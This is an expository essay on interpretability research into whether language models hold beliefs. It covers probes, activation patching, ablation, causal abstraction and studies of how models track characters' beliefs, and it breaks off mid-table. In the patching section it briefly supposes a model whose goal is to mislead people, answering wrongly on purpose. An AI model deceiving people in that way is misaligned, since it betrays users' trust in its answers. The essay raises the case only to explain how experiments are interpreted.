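Chalmers's project, propositional interpretability, aims to describe AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing, wanting or supposing something to be the case. A list of active concepts is too coarse for this. Finding *kill* and *humans* on the list would not show whether the model was representing an order to kill people or a ban on killing them. Identifying the whole proposition isn't enough either, because a system could believe that an earthquake has happened or have an earthquake as its goal.

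The ideal result would be a "thought log" of all of a system's attitudes over time. In Chalmers's example, a chess program's log records the goal of winning, an 80 percent credence that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. No current method comes close to producing such a log. To use a probe, a researcher has to choose the proposition in advance and know when it is true. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into millions of features, mostly find concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, rather than propositions. A model's written reasoning consists of propositions, but it is often an inaccurate account of why the model gave its answer. One partial success combines three probes, for names, for countries and for which name belongs with which country, to read out propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy".

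A complete log would also be infinite. Chalmers notes that if a system believes *p*, it arguably has a standing belief in "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. The same problem seems to arise for people. Dennett pointed out that zebras in the wild don't wear overcoats, which most people would say they already believed, though they had never thought about it. Someone who believes that there are eight planets presumably believes that there are fewer than nine, which raises the question of whether they also believe that there are fewer than 127.

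Chalmers suggests that the log could cover only occurrent attitudes, or only the most significant ones. This would keep the log manageable, but we still wouldn't know which standing beliefs the system has. *Rectifying Belief Space via Unlearning to Harness LLMs' Reasoning* (2025) defines a model's beliefs as all the natural-language propositions that it considers true, however trivial. The paper distinguishes explicit beliefs, which the model memorised from its training text, from implicit ones, which it derives from other information. This distinction is useful, but a sentence's presence in the training text doesn't show how the model arrives at it now, since the model may have seen it once and still have to work it out each time.

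Another proposal is to measure how much computation it takes to turn a standing belief into an occurrent one. Representationalists make a related prediction about people, who should judge a stored proposition faster than one they have to infer. Response time is less useful for a transformer, because every token passes through the same number of layers whether the question is easy or hard. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) cites a finding that probes for truth work better at later layers when sentences are logically more complex, so one could count layers instead. For a model that reasons in writing, one could count the tokens it writes before it reaches an answer.

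A limit on computation sensibly excludes conclusions that take a lot of computation to reach. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* also reports an experiment in which two models reasoned about the same case several times and were asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. This suggests that the weights often held no single answer to retrieve before the model started reasoning, so it would be odd to call its eventual conclusion a standing belief.

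But easy conclusions still fall within the limit. A model that knows where the Eiffel Tower is can probably agree at once that the tower is in Paris or the moon is made of cheese, and it could do the same with any other short clause after the "or". The number of sentences within the limit would be finite but absurdly large. It seems better to count the stored facts that the answers depend on. Deleting the model's information about the tower should remove its grounds for all of these "or" sentences together, which suggests one belief with many consequences. This approach is limited too, because the same weights can sometimes be divided into stored facts in more than one way, as in the four-weight memory.

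### Four conditions for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein ask whether a language model has an internal representation of truth, a way of tagging sentences as true or false that it then uses in generating text. This is more specific than a belief about the Eiffel Tower. They propose four conditions for a representation to count as belief-like, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

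**Accuracy** requires the tags to be mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer. The argument is that true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. If its tags were mostly wrong and this made no difference to its performance, calling them beliefs would explain nothing. The requirement resembles Davidson's principle of charity, which holds that an interpreter can make sense of what a stranger says only by assuming that the stranger is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable, since a model trained on lies could be reasonable and wrong, but decided that reasonableness would be too hard to test.

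However, researchers can only check a probe's accuracy on settled questions, where the true sentences are nearly the same as those "accepted by scientists" or "easy to verify online". A probe that seems to detect truth could be detecting one of these other properties instead.

**Coherence** requires the tags to be consistent with each other. A model that tags "Paris is in France" as true should tag its negation as false. It should also tag "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" the same way. The tags must also extend to logical combinations of sentences. Without coherence, it would be hard to say that the model has one view of the world, or to know which of its tags to report. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the right answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it must be either even or odd.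 However, many sets of sentences are coherent, including those that are true in some imaginary world, so a model could have coherent tags because it keeps perfect track of a fictional world, without believing any of it.

**Uniformity** requires the same method of reading the tags to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that this requirement is partly for researchers' convenience. A model could track truth differently in every subject. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but there would be no single representation of truth to find. Uniformity is also not sufficient for belief, since a representation of what most people accept could be just as uniform.

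Finally, **use** requires that the model tend to use the representation to determine its output, in a role appropriate for belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model advising someone who wants to save money and is choosing between a $50 record player and a $75 one. An experimenter pushes the model's representation of "75 is bigger than 50" towards falsity. If the model now recommends the $75 player "because it is cheaper", the representation was combining with the customer's goal as a belief should. An effect on the output isn't enough by itself, because a model also uses its representation of whether a noun is plural to choose between "is" and "are", and we wouldn't normally call that representation a belief.

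Meeting all four criteria may not be enough to make an internal state a belief. Suppose a model tags sentences by whether experts accept them, and relies on the tags when it answers questions. The tags would be accurate on any usable test, reasonably coherent, uniform across subjects and in constant use. To distinguish these tags from tags for truth, researchers would need cases in which the model has good evidence that the experts are wrong.

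### Does a belief have to be in use?

Herrmann and Levinstein require only that the model *tend* to use the representation. If "use" meant that altering the representation must change the output on the current input, every belief would stop being a belief as soon as the conversation moved on. They are also assessing a general way of tagging sentences, which a model can use on most inputs even if it ignores the tag on one of them. The unused city from the first section is compatible with their condition, as long as the model normally uses such information when it says where things are.

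An unevoked fact is harder to classify as a belief. The activations contain no tag for a probe to read, so the four conditions apply only to the tag that the model would produce if somebody raised the subject. A standby pathway is hard to classify for a different reason. It would supply the right answer if the usual route failed, but it may almost never run, so it is strange to say that the model tends to use it.

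A reasonable way to relax the condition is to require that the representation affect the output, within its normal range, on inputs where its content matters and no other source has already supplied the answer. This would allow a belief to be dormant most of the time, but would exclude a representation that never affected the output on any such input. It would also make the standby pathway testable, since an experimenter can block the usual route. Requiring only that the model *could* use the representation would be too weak, because pushing hard enough along almost any direction in the activations changes the output. Even the physics network's unused energy direction would probably pass.

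The exclusion may matter in practice. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, discuss research suggesting that language models have two truth-related directions, one general and one that depends on whether the sentence contains a negation. They remark that a model with a truth direction that went unused, or was used in only a few cases, would be very different from a human believer.

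### Testing models against the conditions

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested language models on all four conditions. They trained linear probes on the residual stream and on individual attention heads, then steered the models along the directions the probes found. Large models were strongly sensitive to truth, and steering reliably changed their later behavior. Probes trained on a variety of subjects found directions that were consistent across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. The results for individual heads were particularly encouraging. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have propositional attitudes on some standard accounts, such as a minimal form of functionalism.

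This is the most direct evidence so far that one kind of representation can do reasonably well on all four conditions. The result on use needs some care, though, because successful steering doesn't show that the model was already using the direction, as with the Golden Gate Bridge direction. The result on uniformity also depends on how the probes were trained. A probe trained on many subjects will pick out whatever works across all of them, even if the model doesn't treat those subjects alike. A harder test would be to steer with a direction learned from cities and check the effect on questions about arithmetic.

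How much the moderate coherence matters depends on the account of belief. Davidson thought that isolated states that failed to fit together would not be beliefs. A representationalist who expects beliefs to be fragmented would be much less concerned, and might ask whether the inconsistencies occur between topics or within them.

### Behaviour first?

Friedman and Duede think that this whole approach starts in the wrong place. Their main example is the difference between belief and acceptance, which they take from the philosopher Michael Bratman. A defence lawyer preparing for trial may treat a client's innocence as settled without believing in it. The assumption guides what the lawyer does, fits with the rest of the case and may even be true, so it could do well on all four conditions. But beliefs respond to evidence and stay fairly constant from one situation to another, whereas acceptances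 vary with what is at stake. The lawyer who argues for the client's innocence in court may be unwilling to lend the client money. A probe trained to separate true sentences from false ones wouldn't distinguish belief from acceptance.

Friedman and Duede borrow a lesson from neuroscience. Researchers had mapped in detail how weakly electric fish respond to signals applied across the whole body. They then watched the fish hunt and realised that prey produce much narrower signals. When they applied narrower signals, they found a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed. Friedman and Duede treat the conversation as a language model's environment. They propose varying the model's training, instructions, prompts, available tools and the amount of earlier text it can see, and studying how its behaviour changes.

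In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein started from the opposite premise, that models offered very little behaviour to study, and so argued for looking inside them. A model had no long-term plans, and nobody could pay it for winning a bet. Their argument is much weaker now that models write and run code, search the web and send e-mails.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* already carries out part of the behavioural programme. It gave models decisions with different stakes, such as bets at different odds and different penalties for missing a sick patient. If a model merely accepted claims for practical purposes, we would expect its apparent degree of belief to shift with the stakes. In the strongest models, a single degree of belief accounted for the answers well, and the point at which they chose to act moved roughly as instructed. Weaker models were more reluctant to act when the same choice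 was presented as a bet. The test is mild because the stakes were only words in a prompt, but it is the right kind of test, and a probe alone couldn't have done it.

None of this counts against interventions, and Friedman and Duede don't claim it does. They want researchers to use mechanistic tools to investigate hypotheses that come from behaviour. But behaviour alone can't show which of two sufficient grounds a model relied on, as with Clouseau. An experimenter could combine behavioural tests with interventions by raising the stakes, patching the same representation each time, and checking whether the answer still depends on it. Chalmers could welcome this too. He thinks the same behaviour usually has several good explanations, and that an algorithmic account will often predict better than one based on beliefs but explain less about why the system acted. He is also willing to replace "belief"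 with a weaker notion that applies even to thermostats, which avoids the question of whether AI systems have minds but makes a positive result less interesting.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that language models represent the world. In one of their examples, a model learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone, and probes could read the state of each square from its activations with an error rate of 1.7 percent. But Goldstein and Levinstein argue that representations aren't sufficient for belief, because nearly every theory also requires dispositions to act, and it is still an open question whether chatbots' outputs are stable enough to be best explained by goals. They consider the behaviour of models in games suggestive but inconclusive.

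Goals complicate even the simplest patching experiment. If a model's goal is to inform people and it believes that the tower is in Paris, it will answer "Paris", and if an experimenter changes its belief to Rome, it will answer "Rome". A model whose goal is to mislead people might answer "Rome" before the change and "Paris", the correct answer, after it.

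## How do patching and ablation show which representation is in use?

When a model answers "Paris", several of its internal states may represent the word, and finding them doesn't show which one produced the answer. Patching and ablation test the states one at a time, but the results are easy to misread.

### Patching step by step

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the standard experiment as three runs of one model:

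1. **Clean run.** The model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its activations.
2. **Corrupted run.** The model processes "The Colosseum is in", and the researcher records the output.
3. **Patched run.** The model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher replaces one activation, such as the output of one MLP at the end of the landmark's name, with its saved value from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual.

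If the third run produces "Paris", the swapped activation carried enough information about the Eiffel Tower to change the answer. Often the answer moves only part of the way. Researchers measure how far with the logit difference, here the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome":

normalised effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run. The patch raised it by 4.5 of the 6 points between the corrupted and clean runs, so the normalised effect is 0.75. An effect of 0 means the patch left the logit difference unchanged, and 1 means it fully restored the clean value.

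Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer logit differences to probabilities because each component adds its output to the residual stream, and so adds a roughly fixed amount to the logit difference. Adding 2 to a word's score might raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. However, a patch that broke the model, leaving both cities equally likely, would bring the logit difference to 0. The formula would then give 2/6, or a third, although the patch had restored nothing about the Eiffel Tower. Checking the two words' scores separately helps catch this.

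Patching can only find components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that swapping activations between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" finds the components that process the landmark, whereas swapping with an Italian version of the same sentence finds those that track the language. A component that registers that a place name should come next does the same thing for both landmarks, so patching between those two prompts will show no effect for it, even if the model couldn't answer without it.

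### Restoring and corrupting

The researcher can also copy in the other direction, from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run. Restoring a clean value, called "denoising", tests whether an activation is sufficient to bring the answer back when the rest of the input is wrong. Inserting a corrupted value, called "noising", tests whether the activation is necessary to keep the answer when the rest is right.

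The two directions can give opposite results. For example, two components, A and B, might feed a third, C. If C acts as an AND gate, it switches on only when both A and B are on, while if it acts as an OR gate, either is enough. A and B are both on in the clean run and both off in the corrupted run.

| Circuit | Restore A in the corrupted run | Corrupt A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | No effect, because B is still off | C switches off |
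| C = A OR B | C switches on | No effect, because B is still on |

Patching a component can leave the output unchanged even when that component carries relevant information. In the AND gate, restoring A alone changes nothing, although A carries half of what C needs. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, takes an unchanged output to mean that the relevant information was somewhere else, which does not always follow.

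Recalling which sport Michael Jordan plays works roughly like an AND gate, since neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" is enough on its own. Clouseau's two reasons for thinking that the butler is lying form an OR gate if he used both. Removing either belief alone leaves his conclusion in place, so a researcher who ran only the corrupting experiment would wrongly conclude that he used neither. If Clouseau had neither belief, restoring either one would bring the conclusion back.

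Patching also goes some way towards answering Stich's objection that one belief might have caused the conclusion while the other played no part. A patch copies the value that a component had on that occasion, not the value it would have had if the network had used it. If the hotel belief was inactive, the patch would copy almost nothing and would not restore the conclusion in the corrupted run. If both beliefs were contributing, patching either one would restore it. The question of which beliefs contributed therefore has an answer, although the researcher still has to find the two pathways to get it.

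Showing that a component is sufficient to restore an answer explains less when the component is late in the network. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". Corrupting activations identifies the head, the neuron and both input words, but restoring them identifies only the neuron, because its clean output already includes the head's contribution. In the extreme case, restoring the whole output of the last layer restores the answer in every network, so it doesn't show how any particular network produces the answer.

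### What to put in place of a removed component

Ablation replaces a component's output. Zero ablation replaces it with zero, mean ablation with its average over a set of prompts, and resampling ablation with its value on another prompt drawn at random. None of these replacements depends on the current prompt, so we might expect all three methods to identify the same components as important.

Patching and ablation often don't show which representation is in use. Li and Janson (2024) explain in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that a replacement can do damage both by deleting information the model was using and by inserting false information, which they call spoofing. Spoofing can make the model treat the prompt as a different one, or put the later layers into a state they never encountered in training. Only the damage from deletion shows that the model was using the component's information.

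For example, suppose a component outputs about 5 on every prompt, and the later layers have adapted to that value. Its output carries almost no information about the prompt. Setting the output to zero might still ruin the answer, while setting it to its mean would do no harm. Zero ablation would make the component look active, but zero is outside its normal range, so the result doesn't meet the definition of "active" used here.

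Mean ablation can fail in a similar way. If a component outputs 3 on half of the prompts and −3 on the other half, its mean output is 0, a value it never produces. Resampling inserts a value the component does produce, but that value may contradict the rest of the prompt.

Li and Janson measured how much this matters in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, when it completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the answer is "John". They used optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage. For the median component, this did 11.1 percent as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7 percent as much as resampling and 33.0 percent as much as mean ablation. The optimal constant gives the model no more information about the sentence than the other replacements do, so the extra damage they cause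 must come from spoofing. By this reasoning, almost nine tenths of a typical component's importance, as measured by zero ablation, is an artefact.

*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that when researchers strip a model down to the parts it needs for one task, they have to keep more parts to preserve its performance if they use zero ablation.

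Optimal ablation is a better measure of a component's average importance, but it doesn't quite show whether a representation is active on one input, because it averages over many sentences and the component might never produce the constant it finds. A corrupted value from a closely matched prompt is usually a better choice for a single input. In GPT-2 small, this method also agreed best with optimal ablation.

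How researchers corrupt the prompt also affects the results. Some replace the key words, while others add random noise to the vectors for those words. Zhang and Nanda found that the two methods identified different attention heads as important. With noise, one head that normally helps with the Mary-and-John task seemed to hinder it, apparently because the noise disrupted the head's usual attention pattern. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words.

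### Total, direct and indirect effects

Patching measures how much of the input's influence passes through a particular component. Statisticians already had terms for this, and *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied them to language models. The paper uses the example of a drug that treats a disease but also causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease.

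The **total effect** is everything that changes when patients take the drug. The **direct effect** is what the drug would do if patients took only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. The **indirect effect** is what would happen if patients didn't take the drug but took as much aspirin as they would have with it.

In a language model, a neuron or an attention head corresponds to the aspirin. Given "The nurse said that", a GPT-2 model assigned a probability of 22.4 percent to "she" and 3.1 percent to "he", so the ratio of "he" to "she" was about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to about 13.1, and this increase of more than ninetyfold is the total effect. To find the direct effect, the researcher changes the word to "man" but holds the attention head at the value it had for "nurse". To find the indirect effect, the researcher keeps the word "nurse" but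 gives the head the value it had for "man".

Patching therefore measures an indirect effect. In the Eiffel Tower example, the corrupted prompt is the baseline, and 0.75 is the share of the total effect that passes through the patched activation. We can conclude that the other quarter came through other routes only if the effects are additive.

In the AND and OR gates, the direct and indirect effects don't add up to the total effect. Suppose a change in the input switches on both A and B. In the AND gate, this switches C on, but the indirect effect through A is zero because B stays off when we measure this effect, and the direct effect that bypasses A is zero because A stays off. In the OR gate, the direct and indirect effects each equal the total, so their sum is twice the total.

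Vig and colleagues found that the direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total in their experiments on gender bias, which surprised them because the models are nonlinear. In one of their tests on GPT-2 small, intervening on just 10 of the model's 144 attention heads matched the effect of intervening on all of them.

"Direct" here means only that the influence bypasses the chosen component, though it may still pass through dozens of others. To test a single connection, researchers use path patching, which changes only what one component sends to one other component.

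### Testing what an activation represents

A patching experiment can show that an activation matters without showing what it represents. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with the example of a network that adds three digits. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two digits, stores their sum at some location, and then adds the third.

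The researcher runs the network on 1, 2 and 3, but replaces the activation at that location with its value from a run on 4, 5 and 6. If the location holds the sum of the first two digits, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If it held only the first digit, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If it held the complete sum, the output would be 15, and if the network didn't use it, the output would stay at 6.

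Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. The operation is the same as patching, but the researcher also writes a simple algorithm, called a high-level causal model, and makes the matching change there. Here that means setting the variable for "sum of the first two digits" to 9. The researcher then compares the algorithm's output with the network's.

A single match could be luck, but the hypothesis makes a prediction for each of the million ordered pairs of the 1,000 possible inputs. If the outputs match for every pair, and the third digit's location passes the same test, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. It leaves out most of the detail but correctly predicts the results of these interventions. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the general theory.

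Large networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the proportion of swaps that give the same output in the network and the algorithm. A high score is better evidence of use than a high probe score, because swapping an activation that the network doesn't use would leave its output unchanged even when the algorithm's output changes. A high score doesn't show that the algorithm is the only one that fits, though. Researchers usually propose the algorithm first and then look for its variables in the network, a strategy that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls "what-then-where".

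### Learning which directions to swap

Looking for a variable in individual neurons may fail even when the network represents it clearly. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a tiny example. The network takes two inputs, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and computes whether both are true. It has two hidden neurons:

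*h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂

*h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂

The network outputs "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is more than 1.8. Only the input (1, 1) passes, with a total of 1.88.

A researcher can test the hypothesis that *h*₁ represents the first input by running the network on (0, 1) and replacing the value of *h*₁ with 0.60, its value from a run on (1, 1). If the hypothesis is right, this should have the same effect as changing the first input to 1, so the network should output "true". But *h*₂ is still 0.94, so the total is only 1.54 and the network outputs "false".

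The network does keep its inputs separate, but along directions rotated 20 degrees from the neuron axes. Apart from rounding, 0.94*h*₁ + 0.34*h*₂ always equals the first input. If the researcher swaps only that combination and leaves the perpendicular direction unchanged, the network correctly outputs "true".

Distributed alignment search finds such directions automatically. It rotates the activations from both runs, replaces some of one run's rotated coordinates with the other's, rotates the result back and lets the network continue. It then gradually adjusts the rotation until the outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible. The network's weights stay fixed. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a later version that also learns how many coordinates to swap.

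Geiger and colleagues tried the method on a network that takes two pairs of objects and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. They hypothesized that the network first works out whether the objects in each pair match. A search over groups of neurons scored at best 0.60, when guessing would give about 0.50, while distributed alignment search scored 1.00.

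Ramsey and colleagues admitted in 1990 that a covert code of this sort would seriously undermine their argument. Here, two pieces of information are spread over the same neurons, and a researcher can change either one alone. The network is small and its task is very tidy, but the result shows that information stored in the same neurons can still have separate causal effects.

The same paper also gives reasons for caution. In one test, a language model had to judge whether one sentence followed from another that differed by a single word, such as "taxi" in one and "car" in the other. The search found a subspace with a perfect score for the relation between the two words. A second search then split that subspace into one part for each word with almost no loss. The model was storing the two words side by side rather than a separate representation of how they were related, so the first result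 was correct but it was misleading to label the subspace as the relation.

The researchers also ran the search on an untrained network with random weights. The search found nothing when the network was small, but the score rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the input, because there were many more random directions to choose from. Researchers therefore compare their results with random subspaces and test them on new examples, although even a successful subspace patch can mislead in other ways.

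### What Anna believes about the cup

Consider the text "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." A capable language model will answer "blue" if asked what Anna thinks and "red" if asked what colour the cup is. It must have access to both colours, so something has to determine which one it gives.

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied a similar problem in Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In their stories, two characters in a restaurant each fill a container with a drink, and the model must say what one of them believes a container holds. When neither character could see the other, the model answered 95.7 percent of the questions correctly.

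The model processes the story before the question, so it can't yet pick out the relevant drink. Prakash and colleagues found that it marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind, and stores these marks alongside the drinks. The question then produces a matching mark, and attention uses the match to fetch the right drink, a mechanism they call a lookback.

To test the account, they used pairs of stories with the characters in opposite orders and with different drinks. In one example, the correct answer was coffee for the first story and tea for the second, and the other drink in the first story was beer. They copied the activation at the end of the second prompt into the same place in the first. When they did this between layers 34 and 52, the model almost always answered "beer", which was wrong for both stories. This makes sense if the activation held the drink's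 position rather than the drink itself. The second story's activation pointed to the other position, which in the first story held beer. After layer 56, the same swap gave "tea", so by then the model had retrieved the drink.

This is strong evidence because the account predicted an answer that would otherwise be unexpected. The relevant subspaces were also small, with 20 dimensions for the position and 33 for the drink, out of 8,192.

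Some of the stories added that one character could see what the other was doing. Changing the activations for that sentence affected the answer when done between layers 10 and 23, while changing those for the question and answer affected it only after layer 31. Between layers 23 and 31, neither change worked alone, but the two together did. This looks like an AND gate in a real model, since the two sets of activations have to match. Prakash and colleagues couldn't determine exactly what information this lookback fetches.

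Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, tested the blue cup example on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Using distributed alignment search, they found a subspace that controls the answer about Anna. When they replaced the activations in this subspace with those from a text with a different colour, the answer changed to that colour.

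Steele and colleagues then used the same subspace on questions about reality. It had 87 to 95 percent of the effect that it had on questions about Anna, compared with 3 percent for a random subspace. If it held something like "blue, according to Anna", it should have had little effect on questions about reality. They conclude that the subspace is a general-purpose slot for a value and doesn't record whose view the value is.

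The activations that separate Anna's belief from reality are at the end of the question. The researchers took a text that described someone's belief about a different object of a different colour, and copied part of its activations into the end of a question that the model would normally answer with "red". In every test, the answer changed to "blue", the colour that Anna believed the cup to be. It never changed to the colour in the other text, as it should have if they had copied a colour. Activations from a text about reality had the opposite effect. Steele and colleagues call the copied subspaces routers.

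The belief router barely worked on questions that needed the reality router, or the other way round:

| Effect on the other type of question | Qwen2.5-14B | Mistral-7B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value slot | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Router (the larger of the two effects) | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Before testing Mistral and OLMo-2, the researchers decided that a router score above 0.30 would count against the claim that the two routers were separate. This is a good example of the falsifiable claims that Barez and colleagues report growing calls for in interpretability research.

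These swaps show that the routers can control the answer. To test whether the model normally uses them, the researchers removed each router from ordinary runs. In OLMo-2-7B, this reduced correct answers about belief from 95.6 percent to zero, and about reality from 100 percent to 2.2 percent. Removing the wrong router or a random subspace had almost no effect. Removing a subspace sets it to zero, so spoofing could account for some of the drop, but the comparisons with other subspaces make it unlikely that spoofing explains the whole result.

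The texts were short and followed a few templates, and one control failed. Copying a belief router into a question that was already about belief should have changed nothing, but in the Qwen models it sometimes disrupted the answer. The researchers think the copied activations were slightly outside the normal range.

If the account is right, the model holds both colours and the question determines which one it uses to answer. While the question is about Anna, "red" is in the activations but unused, so changing it to "green" should not change the answer from "blue". When the question is about the real cup, "red" becomes active.

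Evidence from a probe would be less clear. In one Qwen model, a probe on the activations for the colour words perfectly distinguished colours in the belief clause from those in the reality clause. The value slot doesn't carry this distinction, but the model might still use it to find the right colour. It could serve as something like the coat number in the lookback account. Steele and colleagues say they would need to test the attention mechanism directly before identifying their router with part of a lookback.

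None of this shows that the model believes the cup is blue. A parent can say that a child thinks there is a monster under the bed without believing in the monster. It doesn't show that the model believes the cup is red either, because the words "in reality" are part of a two-sentence story and there is no real cup. The routers separate Anna's view from the facts of the story, which is different from separating the model's own beliefs from its suppositions. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether they have found beliefs.

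### An intervention for each kind of dormancy

An **unevoked** fact can't show up in a patching experiment on the current prompt, because it isn't in the activations. Copying in "Paris" from another run would show that the model can respond to the city, but not that the fact was in its weights. To test for that, the researcher has to change the weights. If deleting the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris changes the answer to a question about the tower but has no effect on one about boiling water, the fact was in the weights and the boiling water question didn't evoke it. *Weight Patching* (2026) similarly distinguishes activation patching, which shows where information starts to affect the output during a run, from patching the weights, which helps find the information's source.

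To identify an unused representation, the researcher first has to show that the information is present, usually with a probe, and then replace it with another normal value. When the prompt already names the tower's city, replacing the recalled city with Rome may have no effect because the model doesn't use it, or because the recalled city and the copied word form an OR gate, in which either is enough to produce the answer. Restoring the recalled city in a corrupted run would help distinguish these cases. An unused representation should have no effect in either test, although an active one in a more complicated circuit might also have none. A useful control is to make the same swap on "The Eiffel Tower is in", where the recalled city should matter. If the swap has no effect there either, the researcher may have the wrong direction in activation space.

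*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains that distributed alignment search can include a leftover subspace for activity that has no effect on the behaviour under study.

Finding a silent pathway requires two interventions at once. Suppose the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" is normally 4. It stays at 4 if the researcher blocks only the standby pathway, falls to 3 if they block only the usual route, and falls to 0 if they block both. Blocking the standby pathway therefore lowers the difference by 3 when the usual route is also blocked, and has no effect otherwise. A pathway that was already active could produce the same numbers if its contribution made no difference while the usual route was working. To check, the researcher can record the standby pathway's output before and after blocking the usual route. If the output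 is close to zero at first and rises sharply afterwards, the pathway was silent.

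## If a probe can read a fact inside the network, is the network using it?

A probe can read information that a network doesn't use, as it did with the physics network's energy direction. Researchers have reported similar cases in language models since at least 2020. But several of their experiments are weaker evidence than they seem, because it is hard to show that a model doesn't use something.

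### How to train a probe

In "The boy with the keys locks the door", the verb has to agree with "boy", although "keys" is closer. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations just before the verb show if the nearest noun is singular or plural. The researcher runs the model on thousands of labelled sentences and saves the activations from one layer. A linear probe then computes a weighted sum:

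score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*

Each *h* is one of the model's activations, and the *w*s and *b* are the probe's parameters. A score above zero counts as "plural". Training adjusts the probe's parameters until the scores match the labels, while the model's weights stay fixed. The researcher then tests the probe on new sentences.

In a simplified example, only two activations matter. The first is 1 if the subject is plural and −1 if it is singular, and the second encodes the same information about the nearest noun. The later layers use only the first activation to choose the verb form. A probe trained to predict whether the nearest noun is plural will use only the second activation and will be right every time, yet changing that activation would never change the verb. The later layers receive the same activations as the probe, but they weren't trained to make that prediction.

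### Is the information there at all?

A high score may not even show that the model represents the property, because a probe trained on enough examples may memorise which words go with which labels. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) describes a check for this that John Hewitt and Percy Liang designed in 2019. They gave each word a random label and kept that label wherever the word appeared. Because the labels are random, a probe can predict them only by memorising the label for each word. Hewitt and Liang called this a control task, and defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

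Truong also describes an alternative from Elena Voita and Ivan Titov, who in 2020 measured how much effort a probe needs. They counted the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits that describe the probe. At one layer, accuracy was similar on the real task (97.5 percent) and the control task (91.9 percent), but the real labels took 85 kilobits to send and the control task's random labels took 470.

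These checks help separate what the model represents from what the probe has learned, but they can't show whether the model uses that information. Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues found in 2020 that models encode linguistic properties they don't need for the task they were trained on. A stricter control task wouldn't have helped, because the models did encode the information.

### Removing what the probe found

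The obvious next step is to delete the information and see what happens. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, an early Google language model that fills in missing words. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe for a property, such as each word's part of speech.
2. Remove the probe's direction from the activations. For a single direction *w*, this means replacing *h* with *h* − (*w*·*h* / *w*·*w*)*w*. In the two-number example, the probe's direction is (0, 1), so (−1, 1) becomes (−1, 0).
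3. Train a new probe on what is left, remove its directions too, and continue until a new probe can do no better than always guessing the commonest label.
4. Let BERT predict words from the altered activations and measure how often it is right.
5. Repeat the measurement after removing the same number of random directions.

The last step matters because removing hundreds of directions will do some damage whatever they contain.

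With nothing removed, BERT identified about 94 percent of words correctly. (This is easy, because in this version of the test the words were visible in the input.) The results for six properties were:

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Accuracy of guessing the commonest label (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
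| Grammatical role | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
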